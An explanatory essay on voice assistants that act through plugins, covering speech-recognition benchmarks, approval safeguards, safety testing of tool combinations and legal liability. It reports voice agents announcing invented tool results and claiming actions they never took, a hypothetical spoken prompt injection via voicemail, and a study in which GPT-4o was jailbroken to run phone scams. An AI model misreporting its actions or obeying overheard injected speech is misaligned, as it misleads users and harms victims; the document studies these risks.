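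New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar reminder for users of every age and lets the operator give it aloud or in writing. A voice chatbot should give it aloud, because someone who has been talking for three hours with the phone in a pocket won't see a notice on the screen.

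## When a voice assistant can use plugins

Since 23 September 2026, people have been able to ask ChatGPT aloud to act in their connected accounts. Email, calendar and Slack are among the plugins that began to work in spoken conversations that day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*). People who typed had been able to connect Google and Microsoft calendars since the previous year, according to Ganjoo's *ChatGPT Voice just learned three new tricks*. The September update also let Voice pass work to OpenAI's GPT-6 models and use ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones. A Work task that is still running when the user ends the call can continue in text.

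Outside developers had received GPT-Live-1 thirteen days earlier. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they pay $0.05 a minute for the voice layer and choose their own tools and background model, which can come from another company. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 to answer phone calls about reservations and food orders, so some people who talk to it have no ChatGPT account and no screen to look at.

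Suppose a ChatGPT user walking to a station says, "Move my meeting with Joan to four fifteen and tell the others." ChatGPT follows nearly the same steps as for a typed request, but speech can introduce additional errors at each one.

### Hearing the request

A voice assistant may mishear "four fifteen" as "four fifty", or "Joan" as "John" on a noisy street. Someone who types can see a mistake before pressing send.

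In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. The models got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Callers then couldn't prove who they were, so the rest of the task failed too. On the retail tasks, giving callers a range of accents cut the success rate by 18 percentage points for xAI's model, 11 for OpenAI's and 1 for Google's. The accents were synthetic, and the researchers treat these figures as indicative.

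More accurate transcription would fix only some of the failures. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed conversations and traced 26 to the agent's transcription and 29 to its reasoning.

People also change their minds halfway through a sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 spoken requests, recorded by 12 people, with hesitations and corrections. The best system, an OpenAI model, completed 60% of all tasks and 58.8% of those in which the speaker corrected a detail. The other five completed between 17.6% and 47.1% of the tasks with corrections.

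Some systems also called a tool before the speaker had finished, at rates from 10.8% to 41.6%. An early search does little harm, but if the system moves a meeting before the user says "no, make it five", the meeting stays at the wrong time unless the system moves it again.

These models are all older than GPT-Live. On 15 October OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1, which it says is better at understanding accents and strings that mix letters and numbers. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, noted that the announcement gave no accuracy results for Brazilian Portuguese.

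### Speech from other people and loudspeakers

The microphone also picks up whoever else is talking. OpenAI says Live is mainly for one-on-one conversation and isn't yet optimised for several speakers. Someone could easily forget that the app is listening, because a conversation can continue while the phone is locked and an optional setting starts Voice whenever the user opens the app to a new chat.

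People who do remember may change how they behave. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a card game in which ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was teaching a beginner the rules. When the beginner asked a question, a friend at the table mouthed and gestured the answer so that the phone wouldn't pick it up. An unwanted reply is only a nuisance in a card game, but a chatbot that can send email could do more damage by responding to speech not meant for it.

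The clearest measurement comes from *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Veris AI, a company that builds simulations. They tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls about electricity bills. With no background noise, the systems together completed 38.7% of calls. Street noise made no clear difference (41.4%), but café chatter cut completion to 27.4% and television cut it to 8.6%. Some systems answered the television or treated it as the caller. GPT-Live and xAI's Grok Voice coped best with the television noise. The researchers left noise reduction off in some systems, so a more careful setup might do better.

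*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice-agent tests, points out that an assistant may say nothing and still have started a task in the background. A test that counts only spoken replies would miss that task.

The television in these calls was playing technology news, which wasn't intended as instructions to the assistant. An attacker could presumably do more harm with a voicemail containing a spoken prompt injection, which the assistant would hear if the user played it on a loudspeaker. This is an inference from how the systems treated ordinary speech; Meyer and colleagues did not test it.

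A person in the room may also give an order they have no right to give. *MSI-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which one speaker asks for an action that is another person's to decide. If that person hasn't decided, the assistant should check with them first. In *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the tools accept whatever name the assistant gives for the person making a request, and nothing checks the speaker's voice. The best of four systems with tools satisfied everyone's goals and privacy limits in 65% of cases, and capable systems did worse in larger groups. GPT-Live was not one of the four.

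### Handing over the work and calling the plugin

GPT-Live sends requests to the background model as text, so if it interprets an unclear name as "John", the background model receives "John" with no sign that the name was unclear. The background model may still find that no John is on the invitation, which is a good reason to have it check the calendar before changing anything.

With clear speech, GPT-Live usually makes the right tool calls. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-5.6-Terra as the background model and no added noise. GPT-Live chose the right tools and inputs on the first attempt in every case that needed one tool, and in about 89% of cases that needed several.

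GPT-Live did less well when the user withdrew a request while the work was under way, and in 12 of 20 such cases it still reported the result the user no longer wanted. The test scored only what the assistant said. It didn't check whether the assistant stopped the work, which is mostly what matters to a user who, for example, decides against sending an email.

Voice systems' task completion rates depend heavily on the test. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone calls to banks, insurers and similar services, as well as walking directions. The best of five systems completed 49% of tasks. The table shows results for OpenAI's models.

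| Source, 2026 | OpenAI model | Conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, March | gpt-realtime-1.5 | Simulated callers with accents and noise | 35% |
| Lin and colleagues, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, April | GPT-Realtime | Recordings of real people | 60% |
| Bhosale and colleagues, August | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Simulated users on a noisy phone line | 43.3% |
| Meyer and colleagues, September | GPT-Live-1 | Simulated callers with two to four requests each | 39.2% |
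| Sierra's leaderboard in October, cited by He and colleagues | GPT-Live-1 | English tasks | 84.7% |

The last two rows are for the same voice model. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose difficult calls and played background noise in most of them, which explains much of the gap. Across all their systems, the completion rate fell from 56.3% for calls with two requests to 23.8% for calls with four, although the tasks also differed. Even moving a meeting and telling the other attendees counts as two requests.

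Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, also produced *τ-Voice*. In March, a text model completed 85% of the test's tasks when given the same requests in writing. If the leaderboard still uses similar tasks, GPT-Live-1 performs them nearly as well by voice as that model did in text.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 ranks first on Tau3, a newer test from the same series, when GPT-6 Astra does the background work. A developer who pairs it with a cheaper model shouldn't expect the same result. OpenAI also reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. That test covers pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, so the gain shows that GPT-Live-1 is easier to talk to. The test doesn't measure whether it carries out requests correctly, such as moving the right meeting.

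### Approving the change

If moving the meeting or sending the message needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card on the screen. OpenAI's help page for Voice states that on the web and on phones "spoken approval is not supported". Requiring a tap is a good rule, because the assistant could mistake a "yes" from a television for the user's approval.

A screen is also better for checking details. "Jon Smyth" and "John Smith" sound identical, so a user could hear the name read back and still approve a message to the wrong person. A list of eight recipients takes a few seconds to scan but much longer to hear, and the listener may forget the earlier names before the list ends.

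However, our user is walking to a station with the phone in a pocket and may not see the card. Confirming is harder for drivers. OpenAI offers Voice through Apple's CarPlay but tells drivers to avoid touching the device while the car is moving, so an action that needs a tap would have to wait until they park. Waiting is safe as long as the user knows that the meeting hasn't moved yet.

A user who gets tired of this may switch the cards off. According to OpenAI, using Voice doesn't change a user's existing permissions, so if the user chose "Always allow" in a quiet room, that setting would still apply in a room with a radio on. An overheard sentence could then change the calendar without anyone touching the phone, though none of the studies above measured how often that would happen.

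Letting a voice assistant read data can also reveal private information. If a user lets ChatGPT read her calendar without asking her first, a passenger might say "What's she doing this afternoon?" and hear about a medical appointment. If the answer appeared on a screen instead, only people near enough to read it would see it.

Callers to a company's voice agent often have no screen, so the agent has to confirm details aloud. In one of the tasks set by Meyer and colleagues, the agent had to read the caller's email address back and wait for an answer before switching on paperless billing. The callers in that test were also AI models, so we can't tell from it how often a person would notice one wrong letter. Saying "four one five" instead of "four fifteen" and spelling unfamiliar names should help, but both make the call longer.

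### Reporting what happened

After the calls, GPT-Live might say, "Done, I've moved it and let everyone know." The calendar service may also have returned a warning that Joan has another meeting at that time. If the spoken summary leaves this out, the user won't know to ask.

He and colleagues measured omissions of this kind. When users made five requests and didn't change them, GPT-Live obtained and announced all five results in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four systems. The systems differed much more when a user interrupted a five-item report. GPT-Live then left out 3.5% of the items, while the others left out between 23% and 79%.

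One likely cause is that some systems count all the audio they have sent as heard, so they skip whatever had not yet played when the user interrupted.

Some systems also report things that didn't happen. Grok Voice and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished. In *τ-Voice*, an agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address but had made no tool call. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test by Veris AI, found at least 27 explicit mismatches between words and actions in 3,300 calls. Even the best agent in that test failed 29% of calls, which suggests that plainly false claims are much rarer than incomplete work.

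Callers are poor judges of whether a call has succeeded. In the electricity-bill test, the simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls (54%) had failed. Some failed because the agent left out a required figure, so the caller hadn't always heard something false. But callers have only the agent's words to go on, so they can't tell from a confident "your payment is recorded" whether the payment went through.

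ChatGPT shows Live's replies as text while it speaks them, but that text only repeats the assistant's claim. The user has to open the calendar to be sure about the meeting.

### Voice agents built for scams

A criminal can also connect a voice model to tools. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o a web browser and instructions for five phone scams, such as taking over a bank account. They used a standard jailbreak because the model sometimes refused to handle passwords. The researchers played trusting victims themselves and counted a scam as successful only if it worked on the real website.

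The agents succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36%, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per success. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords. The study didn't test whether the agents could persuade a suspicious person, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 36% is a poor guide to what a scammer could achieve today. The study did show that by 2024 the mechanical part of a scam call was cheap to automate. Better recognition of spelled-out names and numbers would help scammers too.

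### Safeguards for spoken requests

On-screen approval is the strongest safeguard that OpenAI documents for plugins in Voice. Its help page also suggests headphones, a quieter room and the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting. Users can also mute the microphone or ask Live to wait until they want a reply. These steps reduce accidents, but OpenAI warns that background speech may still trigger a response.

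The page describes no voice-only limit on changes and includes no commitment that ChatGPT will read key details back before acting. A separate default for voice would be sensible. ChatGPT could read and draft on a spoken request, but ask for a tap before it sends anything or changes somebody else's calendar, even if the user has turned off confirmation prompts for typed requests.

Developers can set stricter limits in their own products. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to Codex gives Codex read-only access and tells it never to ask for approval. These settings work well together because a listener can ask about the code but can't change it by accident. In the electricity-bill test, the software blocked access to customer records until the caller had passed an identity check, and the agents followed this restriction in 99% of calls. They made the right account changes in only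 55%, so a developer should also have software compare each change with what the caller confirmed.

It would also help if the assistant said "done" only after the plugin reported success, and otherwise said that the change was waiting for approval. The person walking to the station would then know to take out the phone to approve it.

Recognising the user's voice isn't a reliable safeguard, because a cloned voice may pass the check and the real user may have been talking to somebody else. But always requiring a tap would exclude people who use voice because they can't easily touch a screen. ChatGPT could instead ask them to repeat a randomly chosen word before it sends the message. This would stop speech from a television from confirming the message, but a passenger could still repeat the word as a prank.

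## Safety testing and responsibility when features are added in beta

OpenAI published its safety tests for GPT-Live in July 2026, when the voice assistant could not yet send an email or move a meeting. A safety test covers a model with a particular set of tools, but the tools available to users can change from week to week.

According to OpenAI's release notes, the company gave ChatGPT new tools or new models in five of the six weeks from 21 September 2026. On 29 September alone, it added a plugin that takes notes in meetings and introduced "dots", agents that each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. On 27 October it let people connect their iCloud mail and calendars. A tester who finished on 20 September would have examined a noticeably different product from the one people were using by the end of October.

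### Why nobody can test every combination

A plugin can be harmless alone and risky next to another. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of plugins. When OpenAI opened plugins to all Plus subscribers in May 2023, there were more than 70, and 70 plugins make:

- 70 × 69 ÷ 2 = 2,415 pairs
- 70 × 69 × 68 ÷ 6 = 54,740 sets of three

Users could switch on up to three of the 70 plugins at a time, which gave 57,225 possible selections. Testing each selection for ten minutes would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. A large company could do this with ten people in six months.

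But Iqbal and colleagues counted 268 plugins in the store on 6 June, less than four weeks after it had 70. Those 268 plugins make about 3.2 million sets of three. The 1,038 plugins that Yan and colleagues studied make about 186 million, which would take one tester more than 15,000 years. Ten minutes per set is also too short, because the same three plugins may behave differently when the user rewords a request or a service returns different text. Testing would also have to start again after every update to a plugin or the model.

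Most combinations of plugins don't need testing. A chess plugin and a recipe plugin, for example, are unlikely to do much damage together. Testers can instead group plugins by what they do: read public data, read private data, change the user's data, send messages, spend money or run code. Six groups make only 15 pairs and 20 sets of three, few enough to test thoroughly. The obvious combinations to start with are those that meet the three conditions for a leak.

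Grouping also has a drawback. It would have missed the problem with AMZPRO, a tool for product listings whose description made ChatGPT answer an Urdu request in English, because nothing about the tool's purpose suggests that effect.

### GPT-4 with chemistry tools

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early example of a model gaining a capability from a combination of tools. A tester connected GPT-4 to five tools: a search of scientific papers, a molecule lookup, a web search, a tool that checked whether a chemical was for sale, and a planner that proposed related compounds. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used them in sequence to find alternative compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous substance.

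Each tool did an ordinary job, so someone who tested GPT-4 by itself, or the tools one by one, could have missed what they did together. But this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the method works or which tools it needed. To learn that, the tester would have to repeat the task with some tools removed, and even five tools allow 26 combinations of two or more.

OpenAI has since tested some products with their features combined. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that combined a web browser, a terminal for running code, research abilities and connections to services such as Google Drive. Users can learn more from a card like this than from a test of the model alone, as long as the combination of features stays the same.

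OpenAI also reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that it tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately in certain cases. Pro is the same model with a setting that makes it do more computing in parallel, and OpenAI judged that this setting could materially change the risks. Giving a model access to someone's inbox can surely change the risks materially too.

### From a waitlist to every subscriber

When OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, it said it would start with a small number of users and developers, study how they used plugins and what went wrong, and widen access as it learned more. It called this approach "iterative deployment". It also warned that plugins could make fraudsters more capable, and that a model's mistakes could do more damage once it could act in new areas.

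Testers inside and outside OpenAI had already attacked the system. Besides the prompt injection and fraudulent email mentioned earlier, they found ways for unprotected plugins to get around safety restrictions. OpenAI used these findings to design limits on risky behaviour and gave the findings as a reason for the slow release. It didn't report how many attacks the testers tried, or how many still worked with the limits in place.

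The slow release took 50 days, from the waitlist on 23 March to the announcement on 12 May that all Plus subscribers would get plugins. VentureBeat reported that subscribers had to find the feature in a new beta panel in their settings, so nobody got plugins without choosing them. Developers still had to join a waitlist to build plugins.

Over the same period, the number of outside plugins rose from 12 to more than 70. OpenAI was expanding the audience and the set of tools at the same time, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new problem. In the note to subscribers that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI didn't mention anything it had learned in those seven weeks.

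### What real use reveals, and at whose expense

The best argument for releasing a feature early is that some faults are too rare to find in testing before release. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000. A team that runs 300 test conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing it even once. The team would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

If a fault occurs in about one in 10,000 conversations, a thousand early users who each have ten conversations a day will run into it about three times in three days. If OpenAI released the feature to everyone at once and people used it in a million conversations a day, about 100 people would run into the fault on the first day. By releasing the feature gradually, OpenAI can therefore find the same fault while harming far fewer people.

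Real use also shows how common a problem is. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says that measurements from live use can pick up changes in users' behaviour. Its tests before release focus on near-worst-case conversations, which are usually very long and begin with bad replies from older models. A model could do well on these tests and still annoy or mislead many people in short, ordinary chats.

The objection is that the public bears the risks of the test. In a drug trial, the organisers have to explain the risks to each participant and decide in advance what they will measure and when they will stop. A ChatGPT subscriber in 2023 paid $20 a month and got a note saying that features might change, but someone whose email ended up in a subscriber's search results got no notice.

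The calculation above also assumes that somebody notices the fault. A user whose meeting has moved to the wrong day will probably complain, but a victim of ZombieAgent would have seen a normal answer while their data went to the attacker. OpenAI might have learned nothing from a million such conversations. Beta users are good at finding visible faults, but finding hidden ones takes people who are deliberately looking for them. Outsiders do some of this work, and Iqbal and colleagues could study the first store only because it was open, by which time its users were already exposed.

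The case for a beta release also depends on how much harm a fault can do before someone fixes it. A beta is much easier to defend for a plugin that suggests restaurants than for one that can make an irreversible cryptocurrency trade.

OpenAI staged some of its 2026 releases more carefully than others. Dots went first to adults on two of its more expensive plans, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Dots were off by default on the Enterprise plan. In contrast, OpenAI announced Plugins in Voice for the web, iPhones and Android phones all at once, and included free users. The plugins already existed, which may be why OpenAI saw less need for a small trial. But people had not been able to control them by voice before, and voice control adds the risk that the chatbot will mishear a name or pick up speech from a television.

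### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-Live

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes.

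These thresholds are far above any harm that a leak from the Lisbon traveller's inbox could cause. A stolen passport scan can seriously harm its owner without meeting them, so a company can follow the framework perfectly and still release a plugin that leaks email.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed GPT-Live before its July launch. It concluded that neither version could plausibly count as High in any of the three areas when working without delegation. The reasons differed by area:

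- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI relied on the safeguards of the background models. It also had automated monitors that could end a call, and it could degrade the service for people who repeatedly abused it.
- In cybersecurity, it relied on the background models' safeguards for delegated work. GPT-Live itself had no broad access to tools of its own and could not run code.
- It did not test for self-improvement, because GPT-Live had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

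OpenAI also promised to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards "before enabling additional tools".

The words "without delegation" matter because GPT-Live delegates in normal use. For that reason, OpenAI ran the card's safety evaluations with delegation on. To judge how dangerous the whole system could be, a reader has to combine the GPT-Live card with the card for whichever model is working in the background. OpenAI said at launch that it would keep replacing that model with newer ones, so the GPT-Live card describes only part of a changing system.

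OpenAI's list of topics its testers covered includes childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. Plugins and connected accounts aren't on the list, as one would expect for a model that couldn't yet use them.

### Whether OpenAI reassessed it in September

On 23 September, OpenAI added plugins to Voice. In its notice, the company told users that their existing connections, permissions and usage limits would apply. Neither the notice nor OpenAI's help page for Voice mentions a safety reassessment. OpenAI had promised to do a reassessment but hadn't promised to publish it, so the omission doesn't show that it broke its promise, but users can't tell from either page whether OpenAI did the reassessment.

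OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its safety publications, includes a system card for GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI released that model on 15 October, 22 days after the plugins. If the card came out with the model, any information it contains about plugins was published after people had been using them by voice for three weeks.

Whether the promise applied depends on what counts as an additional tool. On the plain reading, plugins are tools, and GPT-Live gained them in September. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-Live itself can decide to "invoke a tool", and it states on its help page that Live can use users' plugins. On this reading, OpenAI owed a reassessment before 23 September.

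On the narrower reading, GPT-Live still has no plugins of its own, because it passes the request to a background model, which calls the plugin. The July card referred to tools that GPT-Live could use independently of those models. If the background model could already use the same plugins in typed chats, OpenAI had not enabled anything new in the card's sense.

The developer version supports this narrower reading. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 can delegate tool calls to a text model, and sample code from LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, uses a background model for reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify which model calls a plugin in ChatGPT, but the company would have little reason to build it differently there. The narrower reading is therefore probably right about how the system works.

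A promise about cybersecurity safeguards covers things like helping someone break into a network. It doesn't obviously cover an assistant that hears "John" instead of "Joan" and emails the wrong person, which is a much more likely result of adding plugins to a voice mode. OpenAI could have done the reassessment it promised, found nothing wrong, and never looked at that problem.

In the developer version, the background model can come from another company. OpenAI argued in July that delegated work would receive the safeguards of its own models. That argument doesn't hold for another company's model, so the developer has to find out what protections that model has. OpenAI's announcement of the developer version doesn't explain how the July review applies when another company's model is used.

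OpenAI could settle most of these doubts by publishing a dated paragraph for each major new tool, stating what it tested and which model calls the tool. It already does something similar when a model changes. *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 to describe safeguards for the developer version.

### When a new tool requires a new assessment

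The April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, including by adding significant new features, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This is the right test in principle, since a new plugin for train times shouldn't require a new safety report. But OpenAI decides which changes are significant, and outsiders can't easily tell when a change should have led to a new assessment.

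In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used triggers that were easier to check. It required a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated progress in getting more out of a model, for example through fine-tuning. Outsiders can check when six months have passed, but a chatbot can gain dozens of tools in that time, and adding a tool didn't by itself require a new assessment.

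Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework called for testing models with the kinds of software and other additions that people are likely to build around them. This works well for a web browser or a code interpreter, which nearly every developer will add, but less well for a plugin that nobody has thought of yet.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit than any of these company policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. A company that signs must update its report on a model if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the code gives access to additional tools as an example. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

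This is close to the rule that GPT-Live's users might have wanted, but the code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models and only very large risks. It may apply to the models behind GPT-Live but not to GPT-Live itself. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

### What the terms of service leave to the user

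Testing reduces the chance of harm, but some will still occur, and somebody has to pay for it. Suppose the hotel plugin returns text that a criminal has written, ChatGPT sends him the passport scan, and he opens a bank account in the traveller's name. The criminal is responsible, but the traveller will probably never find him, so the loss will probably fall on the plugin's developer, OpenAI or the traveller.

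OpenAI tells users that each app's own terms and privacy policy govern the data shared with it, and that they will see these before they enable the app. For trades and other financial actions, OpenAI says that the financial provider processes and executes the transaction. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 went further by disclaiming responsibility for third-party services and, outside Europe, limiting what OpenAI would owe a user to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. For a Plus subscriber, the limit comes to $240, a small sum for someone whose identity has been stolen.

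This division is fair when the outside service made the mistake, because OpenAI can't fix a fault in an exchange's computers. It is much less fair when ChatGPT picked the wrong plugin or sent a plugin more of the conversation than it needed. The traveller usually can't tell which happened, because the evidence is in OpenAI's logs and the developer's.

A company's terms don't always decide who is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave the customer wrong information about a bereavement fare. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A restaurant that lets a voice agent take bookings should likewise expect to be held responsible for what the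 agent tells customers.

### Responsibility under EU law

The EU AI Act divides duties among companies in the supply chain. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the firms that build on those models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

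The heavier duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, and do not apply yet. Under Article 25, a company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system by changing an existing system's purpose. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer may have to meet the provider's duties. If a plugin developer sells the ranking tool under its own name, the developer will probably have those duties. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the firms that supply its tools and components, so that it gets the information it needs.

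The traveller would look to other laws for compensation, because a flight search isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act and regulators do most of the Act's enforcement.

One is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries have until the same date to write it into national law. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Several of its provisions fit plugins unusually well:

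- Software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet.
- A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to gain new features after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.
- A manufacturer that keeps control of its software can't escape liability by showing that a defect arrived in a later update.
- If a defective component causes the harm, both its maker and the manufacturer that approved its integration can be liable.
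- An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.
- The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

OpenAI could therefore not defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT was safe before it had plugins. A court will probably have to decide whether a plugin is a component of ChatGPT or a separate product that connects to it, and when a service that first appeared in 2022 and changes every week counts as newly placed on the market. OpenAI would presumably argue that ChatGPT is an old product, and a claimant would point to the latest major change.

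However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. The traveller could have a claim for family photographs if ChatGPT deleted them, but not for the leaked passport scan or the money the criminal borrowed.

Data protection law fills part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can claim compensation from a company for financial loss or distress caused by its breaking the rules on handling personal data. The traveller would still have to show that OpenAI or the plugin's developer had broken these rules, for example through poor security. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the attack, the traveller might get no compensation.

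### Responsibility in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI products, so claims depend mostly on state law and on older rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. The closest cases give some idea of how courts and regulators might approach ChatGPT plugins, though none of the cases involve them.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead so far as they concerned the app's design. The judge also let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product was defective. If other judges accept the component theory, it could apply to a plugin developer whose tool made ChatGPT dangerous,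 and to OpenAI when its model made someone else's voice agent dangerous.

American courts have also disagreed about whether a company that runs a marketplace is liable for other people's products. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another firm had sold on its site, because Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the buyer. The next year, in *Amazon v. McMillan*, the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon was not the seller of a third party's remote control. A plugin directory resembles Amazon's site in some ways, and OpenAI's model often chooses which installed plugin to use, which a shop doesn't do for its customers. But plugins are usually free and aren't physical objects, so neither case settles whether a company is liable for the plugins in its directory.

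Federal regulators have mostly acted on privacy and companies' promises. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and had not properly honoured parents' requests to delete data. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children. The order did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

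The FTC can also act when a company's claims about its product mislead consumers, and a published safety promise could be such a claim. If a developer promised to reassess its safeguards before adding tools and then didn't, the FTC might have a case. It would first have to get the developer's internal records and show that the promise mattered to the product's users, few of whom will have read a system card.
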